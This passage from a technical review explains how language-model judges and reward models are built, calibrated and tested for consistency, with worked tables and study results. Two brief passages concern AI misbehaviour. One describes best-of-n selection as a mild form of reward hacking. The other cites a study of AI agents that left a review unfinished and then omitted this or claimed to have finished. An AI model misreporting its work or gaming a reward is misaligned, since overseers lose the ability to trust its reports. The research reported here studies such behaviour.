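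Wang and colleagues therefore discarded the probabilities and counted wins. One method compares the policy's answers with each other and sets each answer's reward to the number of others it beats, after adjusting for circular verdicts. The other compares each answer with a fixed set of anchor answers that an earlier version of the model wrote in advance, and counts how many it beats.

Suppose the policy writes four answers about Mars. A explains the iron oxide clearly, B and C are correct but a little wordy, and D wrongly names copper oxide. The table shows invented verdicts and the advantage GRPO would calculate from each. The advantage measures an answer's reward against the rest of its group.

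| Answer | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage | Wins against the other three | Advantage | Wins against eight anchors | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | +0.59 | 3 | +1.34 | 7 | +0.85 |
| B | 0.99 | +0.59 | 2 | +0.45 | 6 | +0.43 |
| C | 0.98 | +0.56 | 1 | −0.45 | 6 | +0.43 |
| D | 0.02 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.71 |

When the rewards are probabilities, the policy learns to avoid D but gets almost no signal to prefer A to C. Counting each answer's wins against the others in the group separates A from the rest, but it also discourages C, which is correct and nearly as good as B. Four answers in a consistent order always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however close they are, although Wang and colleagues argue that these counts reflect the size of the differences in quality. Comparing answers with anchors avoids this problem, because two similar answers can beat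 the same number of anchors.

In the experiments, both methods helped, and anchors usually helped slightly more. These results are for judges with 8 billion parameters and a policy that reasons before answering:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench (open-ended requests) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model's score | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Reasoning judge's probability | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
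| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

Language models graded the first two benchmarks and may share the judge's preferences, but the mathematics problems have known answers, so the gain there shows that the policy did improve. Extra computation does not explain the gain either. When Wang and colleagues used the same number of calls to the 3-billion-parameter judge to average its probabilities, the AlpacaEval win rate was 30.1%, compared with about 36% for either way of counting wins. However, the comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the rank order of the scalar model's scores, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from ranking and how much from the reasoning judge's better verdicts.

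### Picking the best of several answers

A judge can also improve answers without any training through best-of-n sampling, in which a developer collects n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a test of GPT-5 as the judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. But its choices achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that always choosing the best answer would have achieved. If random choices had an average quality of 0.70 and the best answers 0.90, GPT-5's choices would average 0.74.

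The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have 0.4 and 0.3. A judge that gives 0.8 to both easy answers and 0.5 to both hard ones has an overall correlation of 0.98, but its scores can't help choose between answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation corrects for this by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores of its answers. GPT-5's within-prompt correlation was only 0.27.

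Coarse scores made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. At least two answers shared the top score on almost every prompt, so the choice between them was random. A scalar reward model rarely produces ties because it does not round its scores.

When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised both shares. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison nearly always produced a verdict, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its separate scores missed.

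Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the possible gain with pairwise comparisons and 26% with separate scores. For GPT-5 the figures were 69% and 80%, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. The test covered only 100 prompts for one judge and 40 for the other, too few to establish which method is better, but it shows that pairwise judging does not reliably solve the problem of ties.

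Giving a judge more answers to choose from can also lead it to pick a worse one. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues used reward models to choose from up to 244 answers and checked the choices with a separate gold judge. Beyond roughly 50 answers, the gold judge's scores fell for answers chosen by the ordinary scalar and direct judges, because a larger pool contains more answers that the judge overrates. This is a mild form of reward hacking, even though no policy has learned to exploit the judge.

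### Standings on the benchmarks

On public benchmarks, the best small scalar and generative models are close, and each kind leads on different tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, compared their own reasoning judge, Mix-GRM, with other reward models and with two large general-purpose models acting as judges:

| Judge | Average of the five | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE |
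|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, scalar, 8 billion parameters | 76.5% | 93.9% | 79.7% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 61.7% |
| Mix-GRM, reasoning, 8 billion | 79.4% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general-purpose | 86.4% | 95.5% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, general-purpose | 87.2% | 95.3% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |

The scalar model scores higher than the small judges on both versions of RewardBench. Mix-GRM scores higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects errors in content despite differences in style. But the scalar model is a Skywork model from 2024, and a stronger version came out in 2025, so the table probably understates what scalar models can do.

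*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split, again with older scalar models. The difference on RM-Bench comes largely from mathematics, where six scalar models scored between 53% and 71% and nine generative models scored between 67% and 86%. On chat questions, the two groups scored about the same. This fits the view that writing out steps helps most when the judge has to calculate something.

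The newer Skywork model did well on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a test of stylistic preference in which each prompt calls for one of four answers written in different styles. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use at a safety workshop for teenagers. The test also includes two rewordings of each prompt to check whether the judge still ranks the four answers in the same order.

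| Judge | Better of two | Best of four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, scoring each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The small scalar model matched a judge about 30 times its size and was much more consistent. So the earlier prediction that scalar models are competitive on questions of taste looks right, although these judges did not learn from the same preferences. The last column is a strict measure, since a judge fails if it swaps even its third and fourth choices. The table also shows how much harder it is to pick the best of four answers than the better of two, which is what most benchmarks test.

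A high rank may also reflect easy questions. In the best-of-n test, adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the good answers. Rank also doesn't measure how well a judge will train a policy. The reasoning judge in *RRC* would have had the same rank whether Wang and colleagues used its probabilities or its win counts, but the resulting policies' win rates differed by several points.

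Finally, a judge can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. Chen and colleagues trained a judge to list criteria, compare the answers on each one and then choose a winner. When they rewarded only the choice of winner, the judge's accuracy on that choice rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When they also guided its choice of criteria and rewarded its verdict on each one, the figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8%.

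## How reasoning changes a judge's confidence

When a language-model judge gives an answer a 7, it has also assigned probabilities to the other possible scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares ways of turning these probabilities into a score and tests how writing an analysis first affects the probabilities.

### The most likely score and the average score

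Developers usually take the judge's most likely score, called the mode. They could instead take the mean, the probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues used as a reward. The choice can matter a lot, as an invented example shows:

| Answer | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 7 | Chance of an 8 | Most likely score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 7 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
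| B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 7 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The two answers tie at 7 on their most likely score, but A's mean score is two points higher because the judge gave B a 40% chance of a score that only a bad answer would deserve. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the mean.

In the experiments, the mean score consistently did better than the most likely score. Using the mean takes no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but a developer needs access to them. It also breaks many of the ties that made GPT-5's whole-number scores so poor at picking the best of four answers.

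When the judges scored answers, they often did better without written reasoning. This is surprising because reasoning greatly improved accuracy in the Qwen3 experiments. One difference is that the judges in this study date from 2024, and the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length. Small models were also an exception when they compared two answers. They did better with reasoning, probably because their immediate comparisons are poor enough that even a rough analysis improves them.

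### How one analysis narrows the scores

Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning often narrows the spread of probability across a judge's possible scores. Once the judge has written an argument for a 7, that argument is part of its input, and the judge puts nearly all the probability on 7.

Suppose that answer B contains a mistake that is easy to miss. The judge overlooks it in 60% of its analyses and finds it in the other 40%. Each analysis then leads to a 7 or a 3 with near certainty. Over many analyses, the mean is still 5.4 and the standard deviation is still 2.0. But a developer who runs the judge once sees a confident 7 or a confident 3, with almost no spread. The uncertainty now lies between analyses, where a single run can't show it:

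total variance = average variance within one analysis + variance between the means of different analyses

Without written reasoning, one reading of the probabilities can show all the variance (the square of the standard deviation). With reasoning, it shows only the first term of the variance, so taking the mean no longer helps much. If the judge analyses A and B separately, both get a 7 in 36% of cases, and A's advantage disappears in those cases.

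A narrower spread is sometimes justified. A judge that works out the loan balance as £669 should be more confident afterwards, because the calculation has given it new information. The narrowing is harmful when several lines of argument were plausible and the judge happened to write one of them.

Newer reasoning judges also tend towards extreme confidence, as the judges in *RRC* did. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, considered asking a judge to state its confidence, but found that the judge was almost always highly confident.

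### The illusion of validity

In 1973, Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky described a similar effect in people, the illusion of validity. People are very confident that someone is a librarian if a description matches their stereotype of librarians, even when the description is short, unreliable or out of date. They judge by how well the description fits and largely ignore how much it can predict. Knowing about the illusion doesn't remove it, as Kahneman found when he continued to assess officer candidates.

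Redundant evidence makes the illusion stronger. If five facts about a person nearly always occur together, the last four add little to the first, but people feel they have five separate reasons. The sentences in a judge's analysis are redundant in this way, because each one depends on those before it. If a judge misreads the question in its first sentence and then writes nine more that follow from the misreading, all ten amount to one piece of bad evidence.

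Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether a fluent argument can mislead a judge. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got 23% of them right. Judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, first seeing only the answer and then also the reasoning that had led to it. These percentages follow from their results:

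| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weak judge accepted almost everything once it had read the reasoning. The stronger judges used the reasoning to find mistakes, though DeepSeek and Claude also became much too likely to reject right answers. Even the stronger judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

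On easy arithmetic problems, the same tendency to accept answers too readily made Qwen3-8B look like a better judge. Its verdicts went from 75% to 95% correct when it saw the reasoning, but only because 94% of the answers were right and it now accepted 99% of them.

Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant but true facts into the reasoning to separate the effect of fluency from that of truth. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false facts had a larger effect. So the judges responded to coherence as well as accuracy, as people do. However, they were reading another model's reasoning, and a judge may treat its own differently.

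*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Lacombe and colleagues found longer reasoning made question-answering models more overconfident, with accuracy falling sharply while confidence stayed high. This is some evidence for the earlier prediction about judges, but answering is a different task from judging, and a judge with a proposed answer to check may be less prone to the problem.

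### Measuring the mismatch

The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of verdicts, gives larger bands more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in band b, and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts:

| Band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
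|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 60–70% | 40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.18. The judge is overconfident in the first band and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the error.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out two weaknesses of this error measure. The error depends on how researchers draw the confidence bands. If they put all 100 verdicts above into one band, the average confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.77. The error then falls to 0.06 because the two mistakes partly cancel. A judge can also reach zero error without being useful, in this example by stating 77% confidence every time, so careful studies also report the Brier score.

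Few developers publish either measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none gave a calibration result. The earlier GPT-4 report, from 2023, did give one, which showed that training on human feedback made the model's calibration worse.

### Reading confidence from the judge's internal state

A reasoning judge's hidden state may contain signs of doubt that don't appear in its stated confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* tests this with a linear probe, which turns the hidden state into one number, as a scalar reward model's linear layer does. The judge first wrote its analysis, expressed its uncertainty in words and gave a verdict. The researchers then took the last token's hidden state from a middle layer and, without changing the judge, trained the probe to predict whether the verdict was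 right, using the Brier score as the loss.

They compared the probe with two other sources of confidence. One was the percentage that the judge stated. The other came from running the judge ten times and taking the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The table gives the expected calibration error for two of the judges, both of which reasoned before every verdict:

| Test and judge | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten runs | Probe |
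|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs with a correct answer, Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | **0.025** |
| New pairs with a correct answer, Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | **0.028** |
| New pairs with human preferences, Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | **0.047** |
| New pairs with human preferences, Qwen 32B | 0.194 | **0.065** | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench, Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | **0.077** |
| JudgeBench, Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | **0.059** |
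| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 0.045 | **0.041** | 0.067 |
| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | **0.027** | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was usually the best calibrated, and it used about a tenth of the compute of ten runs. The first four rows come from the same collection as its training data, but it also did well on JudgeBench, which was not in that data. It did worse on RewardBench because its confidence was too low. The questions there are easy, and the judges were right so often that high confidence was nearly always justified.

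The probe was much less successful at identifying which verdicts were wrong. A common measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. On JudgeBench, Llama 70B's probe and its stated confidence both scored 58%. Qwen 32B's probe scored 71%, and its stated confidence scored 69%. So most of the improvement came from lowering confidence to a realistic level. A developer who wants to send doubtful verdicts to a person would gain much less from the probe than the calibration errors suggest.

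The method also needs access to the judge's hidden states and a set of verdicts labeled right or wrong. If the developer retrains the judge, the probe may need retraining too. A more accurate judge still needs a probe, since judges with extra training in evaluation differed from the originals in accuracy but were about as well calibrated.

### Sampling several verdicts

Running the judge several times should recover uncertainty that lies between analyses. But agreement between runs gave poor estimates for Llama 70B in the table above, because a judge can make the same mistake in every run. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also reports that adding votes helped up to about three to five and changed little after that, since more votes can't correct a consistent error.

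Dadkhahi and colleagues used a small set of labelled pairs to learn how much a judge's votes are worth. Their judges could vote for A, for B or for a tie. The method first calculates a margin from the votes for each answer:

margin = ½ × log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

It then multiplies the margin by a number β, which it learns from the labelled pairs, and converts the result into a probability. With 12 votes, no ties and a β of 1, a 7–5 split implies a 57% chance that A is better, and a 12–0 split implies 93%. A simple majority would treat both splits as the same verdict. If the judge's unanimous verdicts are often wrong, the learned β will be smaller. With a β of 0.5, 12–0 implies only 78%. Two further numbers adjust for how often the judge declares ties.

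With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the share of correct verdicts was:

| Test | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Fitted method, 4 votes | Fitted method, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

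Adding more votes improved the fitted method on all four tests, with little gain beyond about 12 votes, but made majority voting worse on three of them. The fitted method needed labels for only 5% of the pairs, usually 50 to 100 pairs.

Much of the gain probably comes from handling ties better. On the factual test, 53% of the pairs were true ties, but the majority vote labeled only about 6% as ties. Always answering "tie" would have scored 53%, not far below the fitted method's 57%. The translation result is more impressive because only 18% of those pairs were ties. With 12 votes on the translation test, the method agreed with the consensus of the other human raters more often than seven of the eight individual raters did.

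Using several different models as judges does not guarantee independent votes either, because models may share training data and preferences and so agree for the same wrong reason. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that majority votes of 5 to 17 models were wrong 19% to 37% of the time across five benchmarks. They then scored each verdict's risk of error without using labels. The score rises when the panel is divided, when one judge's confidence doesn't fit the others' verdicts, or when small changes such as swapping the answers alter the probabilities. On a set of knowledge questions, the panel was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% of the time on the half with the lowest risk scores. It was wrong 8% of the time on the half where its votes were least divided by a standard measure, so the extra signals helped only a little.

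Developers can also train a judge to reflect disagreement among human raters. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* describes training a judge's probabilities to match the spread of human ratings instead of a single correct score.

### A reward that states its own uncertainty

A judge that is well calibrated on a fixed test may not stay that way when a policy trains against it, because the policy's answers keep changing. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during training. Their method, RLCDR, uses a decision model that their company, FuturixAI, built from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the same type of judge on rubrics.

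The decision model reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. It writes no analysis and never sees the answer key. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities and apply a correction:

reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the averaged probability, and σ converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. They chose a and b to fit 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then kept them fixed. With these values, a raw probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71.

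For comparison, the original Qwen model served as a direct judge, with the same prompt and the same kind of correction. It also wrote no reasoning. Its probabilities came from the softmax, the step that turns a language model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. Its correction was stronger than the decision model's, turning 80% into 55%. Even so, it had a higher expected calibration error on the policy's answers than the decision model (0.141 versus 0.074) and a higher Brier score (0.106 versus 0.077). Both judges gave rewards that were too low on average.

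The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. After 100 rounds of training, its accuracy on new mathematics problems depended on the reward:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Direct judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are meaningless. Here the random reward barely helped, so most of the decision model's gain must come from its judgments. The decision model was also practically as good as the answer key, which matters for problems that have no key.

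The benefit of better calibration is less certain. The decision model's lead of 1.3 points over the direct judge could be chance, since the researchers trained only one policy with each reward. GRPO also makes limited use of calibration. If a judge scores every answer to a problem 0.2 too high, the error cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, which left little difference to learn from.

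When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the decision model became overconfident. It gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. For this run they also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The policy reached 74.1%, and one trained on the answer key reached 75.3%, but this difference could be due to chance.

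Calibration depends on the questions as well as the judge. The decision model had the same weights and the same correction in both training runs, yet was slightly underconfident in one and overconfident in the other. The correction came from answers of mixed difficulty and no longer fitted when 83% of the answers were wrong. Illinois's parole table failed in a similar way when violation rates fell.

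The decision model's calibration also varied by type of question. Among answers it rated more than 90% likely to be right, 87% of the mathematics answers were right but only 74% of the code answers were, probably because the model could read the code but not run it. A new correction based on 100 labelled code answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The researchers did not train a policy against a reasoning judge, so their results don't show whether a written analysis would have made these probabilities better or worse.

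## Asking the same judge twice

A reasoning judge may reach a different verdict each time it runs. Researchers can measure this by giving the judge the same answers again and counting how often its verdict changes. They don't need to know which answer is better.

### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models each judge 761 pairs of MT-Bench conversations three times. Each model could answer A, B or a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs.

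They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The observed disagreement is the average difference between two verdicts on the same pair, and the expected disagreement is the average difference between two verdicts drawn at random from all the pairs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose a judge never declares a tie and two of its runs agree on 90% of pairs. If it chooses A and B equally often, two random verdicts differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. If it chooses A 90% of the time, they differ 18% of the time, and alpha is 0.44. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier counted A against B as a larger disagreement than A against a tie.

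Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3, all well below the 0.8 that researchers usually consider good. Ratings of the same conversations by different people had an alpha of 0.48, so Qwen3's repeated ratings agreed only slightly more than different people's ratings did.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports a consistency of 86%, which seems much better. Two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and 86% of the runs matched the most common verdict for their pair. But this is a more generous measure. Suppose a judge has two possible verdicts and gives its usual one 86% of the time on every pair. The other measures then follow:

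| Measure | Result for the same judge |
|---|---|
| A run matches the usual verdict | 86% |
| Two runs agree | 76% |
| Three runs all agree | 64% |
| Alpha, if A and B are equally common | 0.52 |

The last two figures are close to Qwen3's 61% and 0.56, so the two studies found similar consistency. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the changes in verdict. Consistency varied widely between questions. On 14 of them, about 3% of runs departed from the usual verdict, compared with 24% on the other 15.

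A newer judge on a clearer task was much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review unfinished. The judge ran eight times on each case and decided whether the agent admitted this, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. All eight runs agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single run matched the most common verdict 97.7% of the time.

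### Turning off the randomness

The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same output every time it gets the same prompt. In Yagubyan's test, setting the temperature to zero cut the share of runs that differed from the judge's usual verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

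In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the judge and the test, and the changes were concentrated on close calls. Ayyagari suspects that the servers cause these changes, though the experiment did not test this. Servers process many users' requests together, which can change the order in which they add numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and all the later text depends on that token.

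A reasoning judge writes many more tokens before its verdict, so such a change has more chances to occur. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 at temperature zero on 500 mathematics and coding prompts, judging each pair of answers in both orders. When the judge reasoned first, rerunning it changed the outcome on 18% to 21% of prompts, depending on the other instructions. When it gave only a verdict, the outcome changed on 2% to 7% of prompts.

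This supports the earlier prediction that reasoning judges are noisier than direct ones. However, the two sets of instructions differed in more than whether they asked for reasoning, and the verdict-only judge produced far more ties (43.5% against 18.5% under the default instructions). Choosing the first answer in both orders also counts as a tie here, so a judge with a strong position bias could look very steady. Yorke had almost no correct labels for checking which version was more accurate.

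The changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score. Between the first two runs of the default judge, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, and the score changed by about one point out of 100. A developer comparing two models may therefore need only one run, but someone using the individual verdicts as training labels would get a different label for about a fifth of the prompts on a second run.

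### Bias and kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide errors of judgment into bias, the average error, and noise, the scatter around that average. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives their equations:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Judges also react differently to particular cases, which produces pattern noise. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, where passing influences such as fatigue lead one person to judge the same case differently on different days.

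Running an AI judge again measures only how much its verdicts vary between runs (occasion noise). *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that 19 judges also differed in more lasting ways. All favoured correct answers, but Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy. A developer who uses only one of these models gets the same priorities on every run, so repeating the test won't reveal a problem with those priorities.

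A scalar reward model has no occasion noise because it gives the same input the same score. Rounding could change the score slightly, but the model writes no analysis that the change could affect. The reward model therefore avoids the scatter that lowers a judge's consistency in the lens model, but it can still be wrong every time. Suppose an answer deserves a 6. A scalar model, rescaled to the judge's range, always gives it a 7, while a reasoning judge averages 6.5 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 1.

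| Judge | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning judge, one run | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning judge, average of eight runs | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The scalar model does better on a single run despite its larger bias. The reasoning judge is much more accurate when run eight times, but this costs eight times as much as running it once.

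A judge that always gives the same score to the same input may still score similar inputs differently. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a Llama judge with its randomness turned off changed about 12% of its verdicts when researchers added informal filler words to the text. A scalar model could have the same weakness, though the experiment did not test one.

### Steady but wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two that were very consistent but strongly biased by position. Qwen3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across runs. Each answer appeared in both positions, but the judge's choices were still 19 percentage points away from an even split between the positions. Such a judge looks reliable when asked the same question repeatedly, but swapping the order of the answers exposes its bias.

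Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with people. Each judge scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times. Llama gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only 0.28 (Llama) and 0.34 (Qwen) with the average ratings of nine people, and were about 23 and 10 points too high. The people's ratings correlated 0.97 with each other, so an unclear standard can't explain the judges' errors. Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from a very weak model, so current judges may do much better.

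Some researchers have used statistics from test theory, the study of how well exams measure ability, to assess AI judges without correct labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns that these statistics may describe the test material more than the judge. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items in a test rank people consistently. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Across the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so even a perfect judge would have seemed only moderately reliable.

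KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. When Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% and varied only that spread, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha for repeated runs does measure the judge's own variation, but it also depends on the answers, because less disagreement is expected by chance when nearly all of them deserve the same verdict.

Using correct labels, Zhu found that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A developer could use these error rates to rewrite the checklist. They are more useful than a KR-20 of 0.522, which would not show which way the judge tends to err.

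### What averaging can fix

Suppose answer A is truly 0.5 points better than answer B, and each score from a judge has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the two scores combines, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. If the noise is normally distributed, A gets the higher score 64% of the time.

Averaging n independent scores for each answer divides the standard deviation of the difference by √n. With eight scores each, it falls to 0.5, the same size as the true gap, and A comes out ahead 84% of the time. The last column adds a bias, in which the judge always gives B 0.8 extra points for its confident tone:

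| Scores averaged for each answer | A ahead, no bias | A ahead, judge overrates B by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 42% |
| 2 | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 34% |
| 8 | 84% | 27% |
| 32 | 98% | 12% |

With the bias, B seems 0.3 points better, and averaging repeated scores makes the judge more likely to choose B. A bias that raised both scores equally would cancel out.

Averaging has helped a little in practice. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges checked whether summaries contradicted their sources, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. With randomness turned off, the judges gave the same verdicts each time but were slightly less accurate than in a typical single run. The gain from voting fits the earlier prediction that averaging several analyses recovers some accuracy, but most of the errors remained.

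The number of runs needed depends on how close the answers are. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. On the least stable questions, even 50 runs did not reach 95%.

Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that three judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of 2,351 pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. But each pair had only one vote, and if that voter chose the worse answer, three good judges would all disagree with the vote. Some of the overlap may therefore come from voters' mistakes.

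### Verdicts that go in circles

Even a judge with no random noise can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it judges each pair by which answer wins on more of these criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The judge would give these verdicts every time, so averaging repeated verdicts can't remove the cycle.

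Giving each answer a single score prevents cycles in the ranking, though the order may still be wrong. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. This holds for a scalar reward model, and for a reasoning judge that scores each answer once and keeps that score.

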